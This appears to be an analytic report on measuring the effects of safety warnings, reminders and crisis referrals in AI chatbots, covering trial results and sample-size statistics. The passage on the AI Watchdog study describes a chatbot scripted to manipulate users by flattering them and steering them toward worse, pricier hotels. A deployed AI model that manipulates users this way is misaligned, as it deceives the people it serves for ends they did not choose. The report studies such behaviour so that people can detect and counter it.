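Even the people who landed on a training page mostly ignored it. More than half of the visits lasted under ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly found clear benefits, but volunteers in one of them spent about 15 minutes on the training. Employees who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of falling for a later e-mail than employees in the same groups who didn't. Ho and colleagues warn that this may be self-selection, since careful people are more likely both to finish a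 course and to avoid suspicious links. Among people who got a static page instead, those who completed more sessions did worse later, which suggests that such comparisons are weak evidence of the training's effect.

Advertisements that remind people to think about accuracy also have small effects, but on a behaviour that platforms can record. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports two randomised trials. In the Facebook trial of 33 million users, the advertisements cut the probability of sharing misinformation in the following hour by 2.6% among people who had shared some the week before. In the Twitter trial of about 76,000 users, several days of advertisements cut the sharing of low-quality content by 3.7% to 6.3%.

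These are relative reductions, so the absolute effects are smaller. If 5% of the Facebook users would otherwise have shared something false in that hour, a 2.6% reduction is 0.13 percentage points. Few AI companies could detect an effect that small in a single trial, but across a very large platform it could still prevent a lot of false content from being shared.

The effect of tools for limiting screen time depends heavily on who uses them. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Over 12 weeks, those who could set daily limits on apps such as Facebook and Instagram used those apps about 22 minutes a day less than the others, a fall of 16%. Paying people to cut down reduced use by 39% while the payments lasted. TikTok's default prompt cut use by 1.4%.

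The trials studied different people, so the difference in tools explains only part of the gap between 16% and 1.4%. The adults had volunteered for a study of their phone use, and those who set limits had chosen to, while most of TikTok's teenagers had not asked for any such tool. ChatGPT's break reminder resembles TikTok's prompt. Claude's scheduled nudge resembles the self-set limit, although a user can dismiss it and carry on at once.

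### Trials with AI chatbots

Trials of warnings in AI chatbots have mostly measured intentions or short tasks. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering one question about travel and one about sleep. Half of them, chosen at random, saw screenshots that also had source labels and a note saying the answer might be incomplete and advising them to check it.

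People who saw these cues had a stronger intention to check the answer, averaging 4.72 on a seven-point scale against 4.41 in the control group, but were no less willing to rely on it. Everyone could also open a panel of source information, and 42% of the cue group did so, compared with 27% of the control group. But 30% of the cue group had been to college, compared with 14% of the control group. After adjustment for education and other traits, the interval for the difference in opening the panel included the possibility of no effect.

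Not everyone noticed the cues, even with nothing else to look at. Three-quarters of the cue group remembered seeing a prompt about sources, but so did 15% of the control group, whose screenshots didn't have one. The chatbot's answers contained no errors, so the survey didn't test whether the cues would help anyone catch a wrong answer. The source labels were also generic ("authoritative source A"). Opening the panel is a much smaller step than ringing a doctor.

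Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, measured choices instead of intentions. They recruited 150 Americans online to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. They had scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 replies to manipulate people, for example by flattering the user or warmly recommending the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels. An animated dog appeared beside the chat window. In one version, it barked and showed a warning when a classifier detected manipulation, and the user could dismiss the warning. In another, users had to write a reply to the warning before continuing. Two other groups were briefed on manipulation before they started, and one of them also did a writing exercise.

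| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's manipulative steer |
| --- | --- |
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Dismissible warning | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% |

The dismissible warning cut compliance by 18 points, the only one of the four differences that was statistically significant. The standard error, estimated from the spread of results within each group, is about 5 points, so the confidence interval runs from roughly 8 to 28. An effect anywhere in that range would be large for a safety message. But this is the largest of four noisy estimates, and the largest of several tends to be too high. All four comparisons also use the same 30 control participants, so if chance put unusually trusting people in that group, every version of the dog would look more effective than it was.

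Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that requiring a reply would work best, but it didn't significantly reduce compliance. They also found no significant effect on their primary outcome, how often people flagged manipulative messages. Four out of five participants flagged none. The dismissible warning may therefore have worked without making people consciously suspicious, or it may have made them pause before choosing. An evaluator who had counted only flags would have concluded that the warning had no effect.

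In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested obstacles instead of warnings. They had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with no chatbot, and with six versions that made the chatbot harder to use. One version hid the reply unless the user held down four keys at once. Another replied only with questions, and a third required a prompt of at least 20 words and returned about half as many.

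All six versions made people feel that the writing was more their own, but all six were slower and more work. Writing took about three minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than six with the version that required long prompts. All six also took longer on average than writing without any AI. The version that only asked questions improved memory most. Participants' recall of what they had written, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.38 to about 0.78, compared with 0.88 when they wrote alone.

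Some participants got round the obstacles. One padded short prompts with repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. They had a researcher's task to finish and a $30 gift card for an hour of their time, so users at home would probably put up with less.

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Reddit experiment, the only one of these four trials to record what people did in their ordinary lives. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities. They invited users whose comments moderators had removed and software had rated as toxic to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. Of the 7,393 people they invited, 893 (12%) accepted, and none were paid. An invitation that mentioned the removed comment got a response from 20% of people, compared with 9% for a vaguer one.

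Foote and colleagues then assigned the people who had accepted to a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation. In the second wave, when the chatbot was more casual and focused less on the removed comment, 34% of users reflected on their own behaviour, and some thanked it for its advice. But over the four weeks after the removal, the researchers found no significant change in the toxicity of people's comments, how much they posted, or whether moderators removed another comment. Reddit was also no less likely to suspend them.

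Randomising after consent measures the effect only on volunteers. If the conversation had lowered the share of volunteers with another removed comment by five points, the share among everyone invited would have fallen by only 0.6 points. The trial would probably have failed to detect even the five-point drop, because its second wave had 497 people in three groups. If the groups were equal in size, comparing both chatbot groups combined against the control group gives a standard error of nearly five points for an outcome that half of people show. So the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, though it is hard to reconcile with a large one. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models.

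None of these four trials tested a warning that an AI company shows in its own product. TikTok's test of its 60-minute prompt is a closer comparison for ChatGPT's break reminder than any of the four, even though TikTok isn't a chatbot.

### How far laboratory results carry over

The main reason to expect smaller effects in a deployed product is probably that study participants look at a warning because someone has asked them to. In the phishing trial, most employees closed the training page within seconds, which gives a sense of how much this matters. Participants in a screenshot survey also aren't trying to get anything done, whereas a user who is halfway through an essay or upset at two in the morning has a reason to click past the message.

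Effects can also be smaller on real behaviour than on clicks or stated intentions. On Facebook, showing friends' pictures affected clicks five times as much as votes, and the Reddit users who talked about changing their behaviour didn't measurably change it. The 0.31-point effect that Yu and colleagues found on an intention scale can't be reliably converted into the number of people who check an answer before acting on it. Laboratory sessions are also short, so they miss habituation and reactance, which can take weeks to appear.

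Even the direction of the effect is sometimes uncertain. Gerber and Green discuss an experiment in which Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar showed people political advertisements in a laboratory furnished like a living room. Advertisements attacking an opponent made viewers less likely to say they would vote. Outside the laboratory, an attack might instead prompt people to look up the claim and follow the campaign more closely, which could raise turnout. Chen and Gero's obstacles could also backfire if users moved to a chatbot without obstacles or safety features.

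Laboratory studies are a cheap way to discard bad ideas, and a bigger field trial isn't always possible. If people can't understand a warning in a quiet room, they are unlikely to understand it in the middle of a conversation. Chen and Gero's participants also found a way round the 20-word rule within minutes, which was useful to learn before a launch. Laboratory studies are much weaker at choosing between designs that all seem to work. In AI Watchdog, the dismissible warning did 9 points better than the one that required a reply, but with 30 people in each group the difference wasn't significant.

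A sensible starting guess for the effect of a dismissible message on a yes-or-no behaviour is one or two percentage points among the people who receive it. The nudge units' average was 1.4 points, and the averages for cold texts and ordinary mail were lower. For time spent in an app, TikTok's 1.4% is a better starting point than Allcott and colleagues' 16%, unless users set the limit themselves. A company that expects a much larger effect should have its own field evidence.

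To forecast an effect from a laboratory result, an evaluator has to allow separately for how many users will get the message and how much weaker it will be in use. Suppose a company plans to add AI Watchdog's dismissible warning, and its classifier finds that 5% of users receive a manipulative recommendation in a given week. At 18 points per person warned, the effect across all users would be 0.9 points. If the warning worked only a sixth as well in use, roughly the ratio of the effects nudge units found to those published in journals, the effect would be 0.15 points.

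The company can measure the 5% figure before it shows anyone a warning, by running the classifier silently and logging when it would have triggered one. The one-sixth figure is only a guess, because DellaVigna and Linos compared published trials with unpublished ones, not laboratory results with product results. A small trial in the product would replace that guess with an imprecise estimate.

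## Working out how many users are needed

A dismissible message probably changes the behaviour of one or two in every hundred recipients, so a trial has to be large enough to detect an effect that small. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will produce a statistically significant result if the true effect has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means a trial has a one in five chance of missing a real effect of that size.

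### The sample-size rule

Nickerson gives this formula for the variance of the CACE:

variance = σ² / (u² × N × T × (1 − T))

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome, u is the uptake rate, N is the total number of people in both groups, and T is the share of them assigned to the intervention. Only the uptake rate enters squared. Halving it halves the ITT but doesn't change the chance variation, so the trial needs a standard error half as large, which takes four times as many people.

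A simple rule for the size of a trial follows in four steps:

1. With an even split, T × (1 − T) is 1/4, so the variance is 4σ² / (u² × N).
2. If about half of people show the behaviour, σ² is 0.5 × 0.5, or 1/4. The variance becomes 1 / (u² × N), and the standard error is 1 / (u × √N).
3. An estimate is significant at the usual level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would fall short. For 80% of trials to succeed, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.
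4. Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 / (u × √N) and solving for N gives the rule:

total users = 7.84 / (u² × d²)

An example from Broockman and colleagues provides a check on the rule. They want to detect an effect of 5 percentage points among the people canvassers talk to, who make up 20% of the list. The rule gives 7.84 / (0.04 × 0.0025), or 78,400 people, and they say approximately 80,000. If canvassers could reach everyone, the rule gives 3,136, and they say 3,200. At $3 a visit and $5 a survey, the larger trial would cost $520,000 and the smaller one $20,800.

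The number changes if the trial differs from these assumptions:

- If a share p of people show the behaviour, instead of half, multiply by 4p(1 − p). At 10% this is 0.36.
- If 90% of users get the intervention and 10% don't, multiply by 2.8.
- If the company randomises groups of m people, multiply by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, the square of the factor for the standard error.

Detecting an effect of a given size in percentage points takes fewer people when the behaviour is rare, but effects on rare behaviours are usually much smaller. For example, 0.076% of Claude conversations have severe potential for distorting reality. A trial to detect a 10% relative fall in that rate would need about four million conversations, even with a classifier that never made mistakes.

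### A warning that moves two users in a hundred

Suppose a warning changes the behaviour of the users it reaches by two percentage points. With shadow triggers, the company can leave out everyone who would never have seen the warning, and the rule becomes 7.84 / (u × d²), because the uptake rate is no longer squared. The table shows how many users the company has to assign:

| Uptake rate | Without shadow triggers | With shadow triggers |
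| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 49 million | 980,000 |
| 5% | 7.84 million | 392,000 |
| 10% | 1.96 million | 196,000 |
| 30% | 218,000 | 65,000 |

In every row of the last column, 19,600 users trigger the warning. When the uptake rate is lower, the company has to assign more users to reach that number.

The 2% row roughly matches a reminder set for the third hour. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row. In nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures were working, but the report gives no figure for similar conversations without a reminder. If users would have stopped that soon in 46% of those, the reminder's effect is about two percentage points,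 and OpenAI would need roughly 19,600 teenagers with a reminder or a shadow trigger to detect it. It would need more if it counted conversations instead of people, since one teenager's conversations resemble each other.

A trial has much less power if the true effect is smaller than the company expected. A trial designed to detect a two-point effect has only a 29% chance of detecting a one-point effect. The problem is worse if the company takes its expected effect from academic journals, where nudges moved behaviour by 8.7 points on average. The rule then calls for only about 1,000 people who receive the message. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the average for the government nudge units, a trial of that size will find a significant effect about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if the message did nothing.

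Small companies can use the same rule to work out the smallest effect they could detect with the users they have. With 100,000 users and 5% uptake, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect could detect one of about 18 points without shadow triggers, or 4 points with them. A typical reminder has a smaller effect than either, so such a company should run the trial for longer or pool its results with those of other companies.

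### Leaving out people the message cannot reach

The number of users needed depends on the square of uptake, so adding people whom the treatment rarely reaches can make the estimate less precise. In 2001 the community group ACORN planned to canvass most of Bridgeport, Connecticut, before a school board election. Progress was slow and ACORN moved volunteers to a closer race in a neighbouring town, so canvassers covered only a tenth of the people on the list. Nickerson could still drop the streets they never visited, because the researchers had split the residents of each street evenly between the treatment and control groups, so dropping a street removed equal numbers from both.

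| Analysis | People | Contact rate | Effect of a conversation | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Streets canvassed | 1,900 | 27.9% | 13.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Whole list | 19,184 | 2.7% | 4.9 points | 17.3 points |

Using the whole list gives ten times as many people but a standard error 3.5 times as large. Nickerson shows that adding n people to an experiment with N improves precision only if the uptake rate stays above √(N / (N + n)) times its old value. In Bridgeport the rate had to stay above 8.8%, but the canvassers reached only 2.7%.

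An AI company can do the same when a reminder fails to launch for some users. If the Portuguese translation isn't ready, it can drop all Portuguese-language accounts from both groups, as long as it identifies them by their language setting from before assignment.

The company can also limit the trial to users who are likely to receive the reminder. Suppose 10% of all users will have a session long enough to trigger it this month, but 40% of the fifth of users who had one last month will. Without shadow triggers, a trial on that fifth needs 122,500 users, compared with 1.96 million for a trial on everyone. The smaller trial leaves out a fifth of the people who would trigger the reminder, and they may respond differently because long sessions are new to them.

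### Crisis referrals

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a new kind of referral changed some behaviour of these users by five percentage points, the rule gives a sample of 7.84 / (0.0015² × 0.05²), or about 1.4 billion people, for a comparison across all users. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). With shadow triggers, the company would need to assign only about 2.1 million people, of whom about 3,100 would trigger the referral.

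ChatGPT has more than enough users for this. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users was 1.2 million people at the time. At that rate, a study could find 3,100 of them in less than half an hour. A chatbot with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 such users a week, so the study would need at least five months.

The figure of 1.4 billion assumes that about half of all users show the measured behaviour, which might be true of opening the app the next day. An evaluator of crisis referrals would more likely measure something that few unflagged users do, such as talking about self-harm again the following week. If half of the flagged users did this and nobody else did, a comparison of all users would need about 4.2 million people. If 0.1% of unflagged users did too, it would need about 9.7 million. Shadow triggers would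 then reduce the number needed by a factor of two to five, instead of several hundred.

The variance depends on how people who never receive the intervention behave. Bansak (2016), in *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects*, lists nine such unknowns, including the average outcomes of compliers, never-takers and always-takers and how much outcomes vary within each group. Since researchers rarely know these before a trial, Bansak derives upper and lower limits on the power using only the uptake rate, the number of people and the effect measured in standard deviations. A chatbot company can often improve on these limits by estimating the variance from last month's logs.

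The experiment also needs more users if the detector flags people wrongly. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that a system sensitive enough to catch most rare cases will flag some people wrongly. Suppose the detector finds every user at risk but also flags 1% of everyone else, and the referral has no effect on the people it flags wrongly. Only 13% of flagged users are then at risk, and the average effect among flagged users falls from 5 points to 0.65. The company has to assign 16 million people, of whom about 184,000 are flagged.

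The referral may also fail to appear. Geo News reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit, tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than a dozen accounts and found that it did not reliably suggest a crisis hotline or professional help. OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work. If the referral reached only half of the users who should have seen it, the number needed would quadruple, to about 12,500 triggered users and 8.4 million assigned.

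The five-point effect is optimistic because a trial would usually compare two referrals, and the difference between them is probably smaller than the effect of either. Detecting a one-point difference would take 78,400 triggered users and 52 million assigned users, which only the largest companies could reach in a few weeks.

### Using past behaviour

Much of the variation in an outcome has nothing to do with the intervention. Some people chat for hours every day and others for five minutes a week. If the company knows how much each person chatted before the trial, it can predict how much they would normally chat during it and compare the groups on what the prediction leaves unexplained. A measurement used this way is a covariate. Its value depends on R², the share of the variation in the outcome that it predicts, and the number of users needed falls by the same share:

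total users = 7.84 × (1 − R²) / (u² × d²)

The reduction in sample size can be negligible or very large. Broockman and colleagues cite a canvassing experiment in which voting records and commercial data predicted only 0.5% of the variation in people's answers about whom they would vote for, so using them reduced the sample needed by 0.5%. In their own trial, R² was 25% for a single question and 81% for an index. For a trial that needs 196,000 users with no covariate, these three R² values would reduce the number to 195,000, 147,000 and 37,000.

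Last month's log is probably a good predictor of time spent chatting, but it is likely to be weaker for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a particular session lasts more than two hours. It also predicts less among triggered users than among all users, because it mainly distinguishes heavy users from light ones, and everyone who triggers a reminder has at least one long session. A company that plans to use both shadow triggers and a covariate should therefore calculate R² from past users who would have triggered the reminder.

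The covariate must be measured before assignment. If an analyst adjusts for the number of sessions in the trial's second week, and the reminder works by reducing that number, the adjustment will remove part of the effect. The analyst should also choose the covariates before seeing the outcomes, since trying several and keeping the one that gives the largest effect makes a false positive more likely.

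### When the uptake rate is uncertain

Nickerson's formula treats the uptake rate as known exactly, although researchers have to estimate it too. For most trials this hardly matters. In six turnout experiments, Broockman and colleagues found that the variance from this simple formula averaged 99.4% of the variance from the full formula, which allows for that estimation. The simplification matters when the uptake rate is small compared with its own standard error, which is the weak instrument problem. The usual measure of instrument strength is the F-statistic, which is the uptake rate divided by its standard error, all squared.

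F can be high even when the uptake rate is low. If a pop-up reaches 1% of 10,000 users and no control user can get it, F is about 100. The company knows the uptake rate well, and the CACE is imprecise only because the pop-up reached just 100 people. But if 2.5% of 5,000 invited users name a trusted contact, and so do 2% of 5,000 users who weren't invited, the estimated uptake rate is half a percentage point with a standard error of 0.3 points, and F is less than 3. The true uptake rate could be a tenth of a point or a whole point, and for the same ITT the CACE would be ten times as large in the first case as in the second.

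A trial that follows the sample-size rule avoids this problem. The standard error of the uptake rate is at most 1/√N, so F is at least u² × N. The rule sets u² × N to 7.84 / d², which is 3,136 for a five-point effect. Weak instruments are therefore a problem for trials that are far too small or whose uptake is far lower than planned.

For those cases, the Anderson–Rubin interval, which doesn't involve dividing by the uptake rate, is more reliable than the ordinary one. The analyst picks a possible effect, such as −10 points, and subtracts it from the outcome of everyone who received the intervention. If −10 is right, the two groups' average outcomes should now differ only by chance. If the remaining difference isn't statistically significant, −10 stays in the interval. The analyst repeats this for every possible effect.

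The flu vaccine trial, in which a letter to doctors raised vaccination by 11.8 points, shows how the two intervals can differ. The first row below uses the trial's real counts, and the others keep the same percentages with hypothetical, smaller numbers of patients. None of the three rows accounts for the grouping of patients by doctor.

| Patients | F | Ordinary 95% interval | Anderson–Rubin 95% interval |
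| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,861 | 55 | −30 to +5 points | −32 to +5 points |
| A tenth as many | 5.5 | −68 to +43 points | −148 to +64 points |
| A twentieth as many | 2.7 | −91 to +67 points | No limits |

No vaccine can change the hospitalisation rate by 148 points, so the interval in the second row doesn't rule out a reduction of any size. *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (2020) argues that even an interval with no limits is informative, because it shows the researcher that the data are too weak to support a conclusion about the effect.

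Statisticians disagree about how often the ordinary interval misleads. Angrist and Kolesár (2021) argue in *One Instrument to Rule Them All* that it is usually fine with a single instrument, because the standard error grows as the instrument gets weaker. If the correlation between the unmeasured things that affect uptake and those that affect the outcome is below 0.76, a 95% interval misses the true effect less than 10% of the time, however weak the instrument. That correlation never exceeded 0.47 in three well-known studies they examined. They also criticise the common practice of continuing with an analysis only if F is above 10, because this selects trials that overestimated their uptake by chance and makes the bias worse. Michael Keane and Timothy Neal object that false positives from the ordinary method tend to fall on one side, and would avoid it even when F is in the thousands.

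Angrist and Kolesár's argument is reassuring for economists rereading old studies, but a company analysing a new trial can avoid the question by using the Anderson–Rubin test. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) explains that this test is valid in large samples whether the instrument is strong or weak. With one instrument, no other unbiased test has more power, according to *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023). When uptake is well measured, it gives nearly the same interval as the ordinary method, as in the flu trial. When F is below about 4 and the interval has no limits, the company can still report the ITT, which doesn't depend on the uptake rate.

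### Reading a null result

If a trial finds no statistically significant effect, the intervention may do nothing or the trial may have been too small. The confidence interval helps to tell these apart. In Bridgeport, the analysis of the whole list has an interval from −29 to +39 points, which is too wide to rule out a large effect. Reporting only that canvassing had "no significant effect" would be misleading, because on the streets the volunteers visited it raised turnout by an estimated 14 points, with an interval from 4 to 24.

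In Nickerson's phone experiment in Boston, the calls raised turnout among the people reached by an estimated 2.9 points, with an interval from about −2.6 to +8.4. This isn't statistically significant, but the average effect of volunteer calls in minor elections, 3.6 points, is well inside the interval, so the trial is no evidence that the Boston calls were worse than usual. By contrast, Broockman and colleagues' canvass on abortion had an interval narrow enough to rule out all but very small effects.

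Before the trial starts, the company should write down the smallest effect that would justify the reminder. Suppose it chooses an effect of one percentage point among the people who see the reminder. An interval from −0.4 to +0.6 points would then be a good reason to drop the reminder, while an interval from −5 to +7 would be a reason to run a larger trial.

The company should report intervals for both the ITT and the CACE, because the ITT interval can be narrow when the CACE interval is wide. If a warning reaches 5% of users and the ITT interval runs from −0.2 to +0.2 points, launching it would change the behaviour of at most about two users in a thousand. But the CACE interval runs from −4 to +4 points, so the wording may still work well on the people who see it.

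Null results about harm need the most care. Suppose a trial of a new crisis referral includes 3,100 triggered users, half in each group, and nobody who gets the new referral comes to serious harm as a result. If an event never happens among n people, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which is 0.19% for the 1,550 people in that group. At that rate, about 2,300 of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's 2025 estimate would be harmed. A trial large enough to detect a five-point benefit can miss a rare but serious harm, so the company would have to keep monitoring for it after launch.

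## Checking the assumptions and whom the result describes

Good design can ensure three of the five assumptions behind the CACE. A program assigns users at random, researchers can check in the log whether assignment changed receipt, and randomising whole households removes most interference. The exclusion restriction and monotonicity are harder to ensure, because they concern what people would have done under the assignment they didn't get. These two assumptions are rarely a problem in canvassing experiments, but users of AI products may react to a message they never read, and some can turn a tool on without an invitation.

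### When an unread warning changes behaviour

The rules that Lin and colleagues wrote for Green's turnout lab count almost any interaction as contact. A voter counts as contacted if they hang up as soon as the caller gives a name, if a housemate takes a message, or if their caller ID displays the campaign's name. A busy signal or an unopened door doesn't count. This broad definition usually makes the CACE smaller, but it keeps the exclusion restriction plausible, because nearly everyone who might have reacted counts as contacted. By the same reasoning, a warning previewed on a locked phone counts as received, even if the user never opens the app.

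Defining who was treated too narrowly can produce a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a company randomly assigns 500,000 users to see a banner that warns against typing bank details into a chatbot, and another 500,000 to see no banner. The banner is on a page that 200,000 of the banner group open, and 10,000 of them click it to read more. Over the month, 6.0% of the control group and 5.6% of the banner group type in bank details. The intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is therefore −0.4 points, or 2,000 fewer people typing in bank details.

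| What counts as receipt | Uptake rate | CACE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The banner appears | 40% | −1 point |
| The user clicks it | 2% | −20 points |

The 20-point figure is right only if all 2,000 people whom the banner stopped had clicked. The company can check this against its old logs. If 7% of the people who clicked had typed in bank details the month before, only about 700 of the 10,000 would have done so this month without the banner, so it can't have stopped more of them than that. The other 1,300 would be people who saw the banner and held back without clicking.

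The company should therefore count the banner's appearance as receipt of the treatment, or report only the ITT if it didn't log when the banner appeared. It could also add a third group whose banner has no link. If that group also types in fewer bank details than the control group, clicking isn't the only way the banner works.

Sometimes there is no earlier event to use, as with an invitation to name a trusted contact, which may prompt someone to ring a friend whether or not they accept. The error then has a simple form:

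estimated CACE = true CACE + direct effect / uptake rate

The direct effect is the average change that assignment causes by any route other than receipt. With an uptake rate of 4 points, a direct effect of 0.2 points adds 5 points to the estimate. So if an evaluator finds an ITT of 0.4 points and thinks the invitation alone could have moved behaviour by up to 0.2 points either way, they should report a range of 5 to 15 points instead of a single figure of 10.

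Users who had already named a contact before the trial can help test the assumption. An invitation can't change whether they have the feature, so if invited and uninvited users in this group behave differently, the invitation has an effect of its own. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it has none, because people may ignore an invitation to something they already have.

Asking people whether they noticed a message can't replace a log of who was shown it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw an AI label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. Afterwards, 97.8% of them remembered the label, but so did 29.5% of the control group, who had not seen one. An analyst who assumed that everyone who remembered the label had received it would calculate an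 uptake rate of 68% (97.8% minus 29.5%) when the true rate was 100%, and would overestimate any effect of the label by nearly half.

### Users who avoid a tool because someone offered it

A trial of break reminders has no defiers, because users in the control group can't make a reminder appear. A trial that encourages people to use a tool in the settings menu can have them. A teenager who would have set quiet hours unprompted might refuse once the app suggests it. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pushing.

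*A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (Kaji, 2026) derives monotonicity from a simple model of choice. Each person expects some benefit from each option, and getting an option other than the assigned one takes extra effort. Someone who would turn on quiet hours without an invitation would also do so with one, because the invitation only makes it easier. With two groups, the model therefore rules out defiers. But it assumes that assignment doesn't change how attractive the tool seems, and reactance violates that assumption.

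A few defiers can badly bias the CACE estimate when uptake is low. Suppose again that 6% of invited users and 2% of the others enrol in Trusted Contact. These figures could arise if 5% of users are compliers, 1% are always-takers and 1% are defiers. If enrolling makes compliers 10 percentage points more likely to talk to a friend when distressed, and defiers 30 points more likely, the ITT is 0.05 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 0.2 points. Dividing by the 4-point difference in uptake gives an estimated CACE of 5 points, half the true effect on compliers. If the tool had helped both types equally, the estimate would have been correct.

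Researchers can sometimes detect defiers by comparing enrolment within subgroups, though not from total enrolment. If invited users under 20 enrol less often than uninvited users under 20, by more than chance would explain, some users in that age group are defiers. A company launching a new tool can rule out defiers by hiding the tool from the control group until the trial ends, because uninvited users then can't take it up.

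A warning that backfires on the people it reaches does not violate monotonicity, which concerns whether people receive the message, not how they respond. If, in every hundred users, a reminder persuades five to stop but irritates eight others into continuing, the share who continue rises by three points, and a large enough trial will measure that rise correctly. But the CACE is an average, so if five stop and five others continue, it is zero, and finding the harm requires looking at groups who might react differently.

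### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Two researchers think the notices that New York and California now require could harm isolated users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises an opinion paper of February 2026 by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the university, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State. They make three main points:

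1. Users already know. People form strong attachments to companion chatbots while fully aware that they aren't human, so a reminder is unlikely to prevent attachment.
2. A reminder could strengthen attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding makes people feel closer.
3. A reminder could cause distress. Someone whose only support is a chatbot may feel more alone on reading that it isn't a person, and in the worst cases might think about suicide.

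The evidence for the first point is good. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98–99% of people in every group, including the one with no label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how far it shifted their opinions (12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 with it). But these conversations were about public policy and lasted two to six turns. A label could matter more to someone who talks to an AI companion every night, or do them more harm.

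The other two points are hypotheses, because no trial has shown either effect. Laestadius bases part of the argument on research with users of the companion app Replika. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, an interview with Kokal (2026), she says that some of them felt suicidal after their chatbot behaved erratically. That is serious, but a companion that suddenly changes character is a much greater shock than a notice the user has seen many times. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who get meaningful support from a chatbot. It also suggests that repeated reminders probably achieve little, since most people don't see AI as much of a companion.

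Assembly member Alex Bores argues for New York's rule, including in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, on the grounds that a reminder interrupts people who know they are talking to an AI but have begun to treat it as a person. Laestadius agrees that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. Showing that users know they are talking to an AI therefore doesn't refute Bores's argument, because the disagreement is over how a reminder affects the feeling that the chatbot is sentient.

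The case is perhaps strongest for children. According to Alabama Public Radio's *A new health advisory calls on AI developers to protect young people* (2025), the American Psychological Association recommends periodically notifying young people that they are interacting with a bot, or suggesting that they seek out real people, because their brains and relationship skills are still developing. Laestadius doesn't want chatbots to pass as human either, and would ban companies from being ambiguous about what their products are. She objects only to repeated reminders in the middle of a conversation.

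Researchers also disagree about when to show reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect a reminder to do most harm when a lonely user is seeking support, and less in a calmer conversation. But in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) ask lawmakers to consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where they think the risks are greatest.

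### A trial that could settle it

The experts disagree, so neither a group with reminders nor a group without them would clearly be getting worse treatment. An AI company could randomly assign adults to four groups, in a state that doesn't require the notice:

| Group | When the notice appears |
| --- | --- |
| Control | Never |
| Schedule | At the start of the day's first conversation and every three hours |
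| Calm only | On the same schedule, but never during an emotional conversation |
| Emotional only | Only during emotional conversations |

New York's rule follows the schedule in the second row. The same classifier for emotional conversations would run in all four groups and log a shadow trigger whenever a notice was due but didn't appear. Every chatbot would still answer truthfully if a user asked whether it was human.

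The trial should recruit people who use the chatbot for company or emotional support. JCOTS cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 14% used them for companionship or emotional support, which is more than a quarter of adult users. With an outcome in standard deviations, two equal groups need 31.4 / d² survey answers in total, where d is the effect size. If the notice made people who seek support lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else, a comparison among them would need about 3,100 answers, whereas a comparison across all adult users would need about 40,000. Four groups of people who seek support would need about 6,300 answers, and if half of the participants responded, the company would have to assign about 12,500 people.

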